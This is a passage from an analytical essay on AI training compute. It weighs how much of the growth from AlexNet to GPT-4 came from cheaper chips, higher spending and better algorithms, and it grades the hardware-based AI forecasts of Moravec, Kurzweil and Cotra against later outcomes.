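Cheaper computing therefore explains between a sixth and a quarter of the increase, and higher spending explains most of the rest. If spending had stayed at AlexNet's level while machine-learning chips improved 33-fold, the largest training run of 2023 would have used about 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a little less than OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018. If chips had not improved but spending had risen as it did, GPT-4's budget would have bought about twice the training compute of GPT-3.

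Spending and hardware improvements are not independent, though. Companies spent more partly because each dollar bought more computing power, and they might not have funded a training run that cost 33 times as much as GPT-4's.

### Two graphics cards and 25,000 data-centre chips

The same increase can be split into faster chips, more chips and longer training. OpenAI has not said which chips trained GPT-4, so this estimate uses the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip until late 2022. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, each capable of about 1.6 trillion operations a second. At full speed, the cards could have done 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in that time, so AlexNet used about 31 per cent of their capacity. Epoch AI lists the A100 at 310 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If GPT-4 also used 31 per cent of capacity, it needed about 2.5 million chip-days,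 for example 25,000 chips for 100 days.

| Source of the increase | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips, on ordinary 32-bit numbers | 12 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 16-bit numbers and circuits built for them | 16 | 4.0 | 16% |
| Longer run (5.5 days to 100) | 18 | 4.2 | 16% |
| More chips (2 to 25,000) | 12,500 | 13.6 | 54% |

The split between the last two rows is a guess, because 12,500 chips running for 200 days would do the same work. Their sum, about 70 per cent, is more certain because it depends only on the two training totals, the speeds of the chips and how fully they were used.

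The A100 is 190 times faster than the GTX 580, but computing per dollar rose only about 11-fold, even with the smaller numbers. Epoch AI's price data imply that an A100 cost about $13,000 in early 2023, in 2025 dollars, while the GTX 580's $500 price comes to about $740. The 11-fold gain is smaller than any in the earlier table, partly because AlexNet's team used cheap gaming cards. The price of a data-centre chip also covers more memory, fast links to other chips and a larger profit for Nvidia. If both kinds of chip last three years, training AlexNet used up about $7 worth of graphics cards and training GPT-4 about $30 million worth of A100s, not counting electricity, buildings, staff and failed experiments.

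For more recent models, Epoch AI has calculated this split from 63 models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. Since 2018, chip speed has grown by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. Measured in doublings, faster chips account for just over a quarter of the growth in computing power, more chips for about 40 per cent and longer training for a third. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* gives the extremes for the number of chips, from the 800 Google used to train one network in 2016 to the 16,384 Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

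Higher spending explains most of the recent growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Each dollar therefore bought about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, which accounts for 22 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

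### Smaller numbers

It is hard to say whether the row for 16-bit numbers belongs to Moore's Law. A computer can store a number in 32 bits or, less precisely, in 16. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers needs less circuitry, and the numbers take half the memory. Neural networks tolerate the rounding, so from 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores to its chips, which are circuits built only to multiply and add small grids of numbers. In one tick of the chip's clock, the first version could multiply two four-by-four grids of 16-bit numbers and add a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

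According to Epoch AI, tensor cores with 16-bit numbers are on average about 11 times as fast as ordinary arithmetic with 32-bit numbers. These and similar changes account for about half of the improvement in chip speed since Nvidia introduced them. The 33-fold gain in price-performance leaves out this speedup. If we multiply that gain by the full 11, chips explain a third of the increase from AlexNet to GPT-4 instead of a fifth, which is about the highest reasonable estimate.

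Tensor cores need transistors, but their gain comes mainly from using those transistors for a narrower job, which Moore in 1975 called cleverer design. That gain has a limit because numbers can't be shorter than one bit, and developers have since moved to 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers.

Estimates of how fast chips have improved also depend on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grew by around 20 per cent a year, excluding tensor cores and lower-precision number formats. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives about 36 per cent and credits both more transistors and specialised design. The highest figures come from Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They studied only the chips that most AI developers use and, counting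 tensor cores, found that performance doubled every 1.67 years for 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.43 years for 16-bit.

This is faster than Moore's Law, but the chips' release prices doubled about every five years. Dividing the speed trend by the price trend gives a doubling of speed per dollar every 2.5 years for 32-bit arithmetic and every two years for 16-bit, close to Epoch AI's figures. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A chip that has to wait for data runs below its rated speed, so all these rates may somewhat overstate how much the hardware improved.

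### What effective compute means

To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power, researchers compare how much computing an old and a new method need to reach the same result. For some programs, they can also run the new version on old computers and the old version on new ones. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites one such comparison of SAT solvers, programs that check whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as old solvers running on computers from 2019, which suggests that twenty years of better methods helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

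Nobody can train GPT-4 on computers from 2012, so for large networks researchers use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token on average. *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and the text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors from having too few weights and too little text. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants the researchers estimate from the data.

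Ho and colleagues added the date to this formula. They assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by fixed amounts. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training compute *C* is roughly 6*ND*, and the two gains combine into one:

effective compute = *C* × 2<sup>(*Y* − *Y*₀)/*T*</sup>

Here *Y* is the year of the model, *Y*₀ a reference year, and *T* the time in which better methods halve the computing needed for a given loss. If *T* is eight months, the computing needed halves three times in two years, so a training run in 2023 matches a 2021 run that used eight times as much computing. If better methods halve both the number of weights and the amount of text needed every 16 months, the computing needed halves every eight months.

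### Matching AlexNet with less computing

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured *T* for image recognition without a scaling law. They trained their own AlexNet, which put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures. They then trained newer networks from public code and compared how many operations each network needed to reach that score.

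| Network | How many times fewer passes through the images | How many times less arithmetic per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet, 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 times |

The computing needed fell 44-fold in seven years, which means it halved every 16 months. Moore's Law gives only an 11-fold gain over the same period. GoogLeNet needed less computing than AlexNet because it learned in far fewer passes, even though each pass took more arithmetic. ShuffleNet mostly reduced the arithmetic in each pass.

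The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final score after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also reduced the size of the weight adjustments more smoothly than the public code did, and this alone often improved the newer networks' results two- to fourfold.

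In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) raised a more general objection. An old network can reach an easy target score with a bit more computing, which makes better methods appear to matter little, but it might never reach a very hard one, which makes better methods appear to explain everything. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold with the choice of target.

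They fitted a formula to published ImageNet results, using an expanded version of a collection of 124 models, so they didn't have to pick a target. The formula predicts accuracy from the year, the training compute and the number of training images. They estimated that the computing needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, although the true figure could be anywhere from four to 25 months.

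To divide the credit for a particular improvement, they used Shapley values, an idea from game theory. Suppose an old network gets 60 per cent of images right, more computing alone would raise that to 70, better methods alone to 75, and both together to 80. Added first, computing brings ten points, but added after the methods it brings only five. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so computing gets 7.5 points and methods 12.5. Applied to real networks, this gave:

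| Improvement since AlexNet, up to | Methods | Computing | More images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |

The two later networks, BiT-L and ViT-H/14, used far more computing and images, and methods and computing contributed about equally to their improvement in accuracy. But computing's share includes growth from higher spending as well as from cheaper chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, ViT-H/14 took about 9,000 times the training compute of AlexNet, and better price-performance explains roughly 30 per cent of that increase. Cheaper chips would then account for about an eighth of the improvement in accuracy.

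Ho and colleagues did much the same for language. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank. They then tried about 90 versions of their formula to see which best predicted held-back results. The computing needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of about five to 14 months. The amount of computing used grew even faster, and they concluded that it contributed more to the improvement than methods did. The halving time is very close to the one for vision, but Besiroglu and Erdil worked on both studies and the approach is similar, so an error in it would probably affect both.

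### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated that halving the computing needed every eight months or so implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, they trained small language models, removed one invention at a time and measured how much more computing the model then needed. Together, the inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions, whose effects they took from earlier research, added less than another tenfold, so the total gain was under 100-fold.

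Most of the missing gain depended on model size. Before 2017, the usual network for language was the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, which replaced it, compares all the words at once. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. By extending this trend to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

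In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a case in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger at the size of 2025 models than at the size of 2018 models, Ho and colleagues' method would show a further tenfold gain from better algorithms, although no algorithm had improved since the switch. A steady halving every eight months may therefore reflect one big invention that became more valuable as budgets grew.

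Byrnes estimated that, excluding the transformer, better methods have raised learning efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He grouped other improvements separately. Some, such as better training text, raise a model's scores without necessarily making it learn more efficiently. Others use more of each chip's capacity, and those gains end once the chip is fully used.

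Byrnes also suspected that companies count some gains twice. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, or 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suggested how such a number might arise. A company that uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity buys more chips, and problems in connecting them lower this to 40 per cent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 per cent. The company may record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, but an outsider sees only that it has more chips and uses them as well as before.

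As a check, Byrnes compared GPT-2 with nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggested that a factor of six came from cheaper hardware, five from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the chips and eight from better training text. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and didn't test them, and he says he has no experience of training language models. His point about size is better supported because it rests on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

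Both estimates in this dispute imply that computing contributed more than methods did between AlexNet and GPT-4, and that most of that computing came from spending. At Ho and colleagues' rate, better methods would have added 14.9 doublings to the 25.4 from training compute. Methods would then account for 37 per cent of the growth in effective compute, and cheaper chips for about an eighth. If methods gave only a 100-fold gain, the upper limit from Gundlach and colleagues' small models, the share from methods would fall to 21 per cent and the share from cheaper chips would rise to about a sixth. The calculation is rough because it applies a rate measured on language models to a period that starts with a vision network.

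### Why the split is not clean

It is hard to divide progress between computing power and methods, because each depended on the other. The transformer's advantage at large sizes came partly from the people who designed it and partly from the chips and budgets that made large sizes possible. But a company that had spent GPT-4's budget on LSTMs, an older design, would have got much less for its money.

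Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to choosing between two ordinary programs. The first takes time proportional to the square of the number of items. The second takes time proportional to the number of items, but needs a long preparation. On a small machine the first program is faster, so a sensible programmer uses it until faster machines make larger jobs possible, then switches to the second. A count of "better methods" would include the switch as a new gain, even if the second program had been known for years. The vision transformer is one of the inventions that didn't help Karpathy at the size of the 1989 digit reader.

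Researchers also find methods by running experiments, which use computing. EfficientNet-b0, the network behind the 44-fold saving, came partly from an automatic search in which a computer tried many designs and kept the good ones. Hernandez and Brown counted the computing needed to train the network but not to find it. Epoch AI estimates that one such search, which Google ran on small images in 2016, took 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, nearly 5,000 times the training compute of AlexNet.

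Some methods exist only because of a particular chip. An LSTM has to finish one word before it starts the next, which leaves most of a graphics chip idle, while a transformer can process a whole text in parallel. The transformer succeeded partly because it suited the hardware Nvidia was already selling. So the share of progress that researchers credit to hardware probably understates what would have been lost without it. Researchers can estimate fairly well how much of the computing power came from better chips and how much from more spending, but not how many of the methods anyone would have discovered on the machines of 2000.

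### How much computing it takes to halve an error

Each further improvement takes more computing than the last. Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, set out a theoretical minimum for the increase. Halving a statistical model's error takes about four times as many examples. If the model also has to grow in step with the examples, computing grows 16-fold (four times four). In published results on ImageNet, computing grew much faster, with about the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error took about 500 times as much (2<sup>9</sup> is 512).

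At one doubling every two years, chips alone would take 18 years to provide a roughly 500-fold increase in computing power. Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress along the same lines would soon become too expensive and emit too much carbon.

The ninth power is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. Some ImageNet pictures have the wrong label, and no amount of computing will remove the errors these cause, so each further halving of the total error takes a larger increase in computing as networks approach that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that halving only the part of the error that depends on computing takes about 90 times as much computing. For language, the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published also give about 90 times. Halving the error from too few weights takes 7.7 times as many weights, halving the error from too little text takes 12 times as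 much text, and the computing needed grows with the product of the two. Later researchers refitted the same data and got about 50 times.

Moore's Law alone would take 13 years to deliver even a 90-fold rise in computing power. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020, such a rise takes less than three. This difference is the clearest sign of how much recent progress has depended on spending. Halving the error can still be worth the money, because a model whose predictions improve only slightly may go from failing a task to doing it reliably. The loss, which measures prediction error, is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model is.

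### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and reward, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that seventy years of AI research showed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers first tried to build in human knowledge of the subject. This helped for a while and satisfied the researchers, but each time a simpler approach based on search or learning overtook it as computing got cheaper. Sutton found the lesson bitter because researchers kept having to relearn it. He attributed the pattern ultimately to the exponential fall in the cost of computing, of which Moore's Law is the best-known part.

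Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks had human knowledge built in, because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. People also had to collect and label the training images. He argued that every new kind of problem seemed to need a new network designed by hand, that Moore's Law was slowing, and that these systems used too much power to run on small robots. He thought researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

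Sutton was right about which methods would work best. When he wrote, OpenAI and others were just beginning to enlarge language models, which went on to learn to parse and answer questions with almost none of the hand-written knowledge that earlier programs relied on. Brooks's claim about new kinds of problem has also turned out to be wrong, because developers now use the transformer for text, images and sound with fairly small changes.

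Sutton's explanation fits the earlier decades better than the recent ones. LeCun's digit reader and AlexNet each trained for less than a week on modest equipment, so nearly all the increase in computing between them came from better hardware. Between AlexNet and GPT-4, the falling cost of computing explains only about a fifth of the increase. General methods still won, but mainly because companies were willing to pay for over a million times as much computing at constant prices.

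That supports Brooks's point about cost. He was also right that ingenuity would still matter, since much of the spending would have achieved little without the transformer. But he underestimated how far developers could get by spending more while chips improved at their usual pace. His warning about a slowdown in Moore's Law mattered less than he expected because most of the growth in computing power no longer depended on it.

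## How well did forecasts based on hardware do?

A hardware-based forecast predicts that machines will gain an ability when enough computing power for it becomes affordable. The forecaster needs a trend in the price of computing, which is available from decades of records, and an estimate of how much computing the ability needs, for which there are no records. Moravec, Kurzweil and, later, Ajeya Cotra all based their estimates of the computing needed on the human brain, because nothing else could already do everything they wanted a machine to do.

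### From the retina to the brain

Moravec began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its work resembles what a robot's vision program does. His calculation had four steps:

1. The optic nerve carries about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
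3. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

Moravec had written vision programs himself, so the third step is fairly solid. The fourth step assumes that every part of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that somebody can write equally efficient programs for all of it. Moravec (2000) called this step a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*.

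The result depends heavily on whether one compares the retina and the brain by volume or by number of neurons. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many. Scaling up by neurons would therefore give 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, a hundredth of his estimate. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, but nobody had shown that a larger neuron does proportionally more computing.

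Moravec thought computer chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because nobody has measured that fraction. If Moravec's estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

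### A target that moved

The figure of 10<sup>14</sup> was not Moravec's first. In 2004, Moravec described how his estimates had changed over thirty years:

| When | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | When and at what price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10<sup>12</sup> | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| Late 1970s | The same | 10<sup>12</sup> | In about 20 years, as one supercomputer |
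| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10<sup>14</sup> | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

Moravec's date slipped by around 40 years between the first row and the third, mostly because he stopped expecting anyone to fund a huge project. In 1974 he imagined one on the scale of the Apollo moon landings that would connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. Getting the same computing power for $10,000 instead of $3 billion takes about 18 doublings of price-performance, or 36 years at one doubling every two years. Raising the target tenfold adds about seven more years. Together these changes move the date from 1984 to 2027, close to the one he gave.

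Moravec's last change called for ten times the power at a tenth of the price, which should have added another 13 years to his forecast at the old pace. It added almost none because the price of computing had started to fall faster. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) plotted the power per dollar of 150 computers built since 1900 and found that the doubling time had shrunk from two years to one.

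Moravec's papers from the 1970s show how rough the early estimates were. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) calculated that the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. The computer took at least 160 seconds to apply one simple filter to a million-dot picture, and he estimated that the visual system applies 10,000 such filters a second. He then allowed for a saving of about tenfold because a program can skip parts of the picture, and judged that the electronics industry could close a millionfold gap in ten years.

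Moravec was more cautious about price in a second 1978 paper, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. He expected a $10 million computer with the power of a million PDP-10s by the twenty-first century. This was about right, since by 1998 supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could do a few million MIPS, somewhat more than a million PDP-10s. But by then he had raised his target a hundredfold, so he no longer counted those machines as equal to a brain.

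In the same paper, Moravec predicted "truly smart machines by 2010" from an analogy with evolution. Evolution took about 300 million years for each step from the first neurons to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from simple vertebrates to people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, in his view, semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he expected the next step 30 years later. The two sequences have only their roughly even steps in common, and the prediction failed.

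### The brain's power in a home computer

In 1998, Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. An AI program that year could typically use about 500 MIPS, so his prediction required between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers would have reached that speed by 2016 at the one-year doubling time of the late 1990s, and by 2033 at a two-year doubling time, so his prediction allowed for a considerable slowdown.

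Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. It can do about 105 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, slightly more than Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup>. Shops often charged more, and the rest of the computer costs extra, but the card met his forecast for processing speed about five years before the deadline.

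However, Moravec was right only if operations on a graphics card count as instructions. Nvidia's figure counts a multiplication and its accompanying addition as two operations, so counting them as one instruction halves the speed. The card also reaches this speed only on work that splits into thousands of identical pieces. A good main processor might have 16 cores, each completing three instructions per clock cycle at five billion cycles a second. That is 240,000 MIPS, about a four-hundredth of Moravec's target. But he derived the target from edge detection, which a graphics card does very well, so its larger count seems fair for vision.

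Moravec's forecast was much further off for memory. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, or 100 million megabytes in total. He expected cheap machines of the 2020s to have that much memory as well as enough speed. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that amount.

A computer with an RTX 5090 does not behave like a person. Moravec never claimed that hardware would be enough without programs, which he expected manufacturers to train on much larger computers. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 100 days, its chips together averaged about 24,000 times the speed Moravec estimated for a brain. A single RTX 5090 would need more than 6,000 years to do the same training. Someone who accepted his estimate and expected training to follow automatically would have greatly underestimated the computation required.

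### The flooded landscape

Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would match people. He described human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998, he thought the slow flood of computing power had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century.

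He was right about arithmetic, board games and theorem proving, but most of that progress had already happened when he made the forecast. Computers did arithmetic better than clerks in the 1950s, the program Chinook overtook the best draughts players in 1994, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In 1996 a theorem-proving program ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years.

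Computers have not mastered social interaction and physical skill at the same time, though Moravec's map put them at the same height because evolution had worked on both for a very long time. In the short chats of the 2025 Turing test, GPT-4.5 often passed for a person, but nobody would yet trust a robot to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Moravec could fairly object that a text chat is only part of social interaction, with no faces, voices or gestures. Even so, someone using his map in 1998 would hardly have expected fluent conversation before competent housework.

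The supply of training data probably explains this order better than computing power does. Language models can learn directly from the enormous number of conversations people have written down. Nobody has recorded hand movements on that scale, including the forces involved and how the objects feel.

Moravec's predictions for robots show the same problem. In 2000 he expected "universal robots", as big as people and able to do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010. He thought 5,000 MIPS, which he compared to a lizard's brain, would be enough. Ordinary laptops have had that much for about twenty years, but there are still no such robots in homes. He was closer with robot vacuum cleaners, which he expected to come first. iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002, although early models wandered around the room and didn't learn its layout, as he had imagined they would.

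### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil put dates on his predictions, which made them easier to check. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019.

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The table gives his ratings for seven that concern speech, translation and vision, with what people could actually do at the end of 2009:

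| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's rating | Situation at the end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| People create most text by dictation, which is far more accurate than human transcribers | Partially correct | People typed most text |
| Spoken-language interfaces are everywhere and handle routine business precisely | Partially correct | Such systems existed but were not everywhere |
| People commonly use telephones that translate speech between many languages | Essentially correct | The first phone apps were a few months old and covered few languages |
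| Hearing people commonly use devices that translate speech as they listen | Correct | The same few apps |
| Deaf people commonly use portable devices that transcribe speech | Partially correct | The technology existed, but its main supplier had not aimed it at deaf people |
| Computers have cameras and reliably recognise their owners' faces | Correct | Cameras were common, but photos could fool the face login on several laptops |
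| Palm-sized machines read print aloud to blind people | Correct | Kurzweil's own company had sold one since 2008 |

On a strict reading, only the last of these was clearly true. The third and fourth are nearly the same prediction, and Kurzweil supported both with the same translation app, yet he gave them different ratings. His evidence mostly shows that a product existed, but several of the predictions were that people would commonly use it. At the time, he had made an even stronger claim about translation. *'Human' machines*, a 1999 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that he promised the translating telephone would be "perfected" within ten years and would speak in the caller's own voice.

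Other people graded Kurzweil's predictions lower than he did. *Kurzweil's predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, graded a sample of them. The reviewer read Kurzweil's own assessment only afterwards, and found that Kurzweil had interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Alex Knapp went through the list for Forbes and found most of it wrong, according to The New Atlantis. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* reports that an earlier assessment of the 2009 predictions found about as many right as wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

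IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* cites an assessment in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions from the same book and rated 89 entirely correct. Both the count and the percentage correct depend on how one divides the text, because splitting one successful prediction into three raises both.

Kurzweil reasonably answered some of this by writing that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries, not a few years. Phones that translate speech and recognise their owners' faces became common within about ten years of his date. He therefore predicted the technologies well but their timing poorly. His dictation forecast remains wrong, because most text is still typed.

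His hardware forecast was also too optimistic. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion operations a second by 2009. In 2010 IBM was building such a machine, nearly eight times as fast as any then running, and planned to start it in 2012.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

Armstrong organised a larger grading of the 2019 predictions, which he divided into 105 statements. The call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, asked each person to judge at least ten on a five-point scale, in random order, by how things stood in 2019. Random order matters because most volunteers might otherwise have graded only the start of the list. In the end 34 people returned answers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the result:

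| Judgement | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The volunteers interpreted ambiguous predictions themselves and were readers of a forum interested in forecasting, so another group might have marked more generously. It would have to be much more generous to raise 24 per cent to a good score. Kurzweil lost many points on virtual reality. He expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could mistake a caller for someone in the room.

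Kurzweil also predicted that people in 2019 would interact with computers mostly through gestures and two-way spoken conversation, according to *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a list posted online. The prediction about speech was false, because people in 2019 mostly typed and tapped. A lenient grader could count swiping a phone screen as a gesture. Kurzweil did better in predicting that massively parallel neural networks would be widely used, which few people would have thought likely in 1999.

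In the same list, Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 device would roughly match the human brain by 2019. He put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Nvidia's best home graphics card in early 2019, the RTX 2080 Ti, cost a little over $1,000 and did about 13 trillion 32-bit operations a second, roughly 1/1,500 of Kurzweil's figure. Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated much the same trend, so Moravec was right about hardware and Kurzweil wrong largely because their estimates for the brain differed.

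Kurzweil's best-known prediction is still open. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. The rules are much stricter than those of the 2025 study in which GPT-4.5 did well, because each judge interviews every candidate for two hours instead of five minutes. No machine is known to have passed under those rules, and the bet has three years to run.

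In 2010 Kurzweil described a film he was making in which his computer character fails the test in 2029, so Kapor wins their bet, but passes it in 2033. He argued that his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct" if that happened. That may be a fair argument about whether machines will ever converse like people, but the bet was about the date, so the argument would excuse a loss.

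### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, produced a much more detailed forecast. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had estimated the computing needed to run a mind, while Cotra estimated the training compute needed to produce one. Her method had four steps:

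1. Estimate how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra used several different estimates from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.
2. Reduce this requirement each year to allow for algorithmic progress.
3. Estimate how many FLOP the largest training run could use each year, from the price of computing and the amount that developers would be willing to spend.
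4. For each year, add up the weights of the estimates that have become affordable. The total is the probability that developers can train such a model by then.

The simplest anchor is the number of operations a human brain does in a lifetime. If the brain does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure, it does about 10<sup>24</sup> in the first 30 years of life. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because machines might learn much less efficiently than people.

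Cotra's central anchors assumed a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain and needs a very large number of training examples. The total computing needed for training then depends on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback. Each example takes one second of computing at the brain's rate if the task lasts a second, and about 32 million times as much if it lasts a year. Cotra calculated the total for several task lengths.

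At the other extreme, she estimated the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, since evolution produced the human brain. Nearly all of that computing came from nematodes, tiny worms that exist in vast numbers.

When she combined the anchors, the median date fell in the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved it to about 2040.

### What went wrong with the forecast

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He used John Crox's comparison of a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about spending and the price of computing, so they had in effect predicted the boom in data centres. But they left out the growth in the length of training runs and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

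| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, from spending, prices and longer training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The first forecast figure follows from the other two. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the error came from algorithmic progress. A difference in yearly growth matters a great deal over increases in effective compute as large as those in this model. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the forecast rate and less than 12 at the later estimate.

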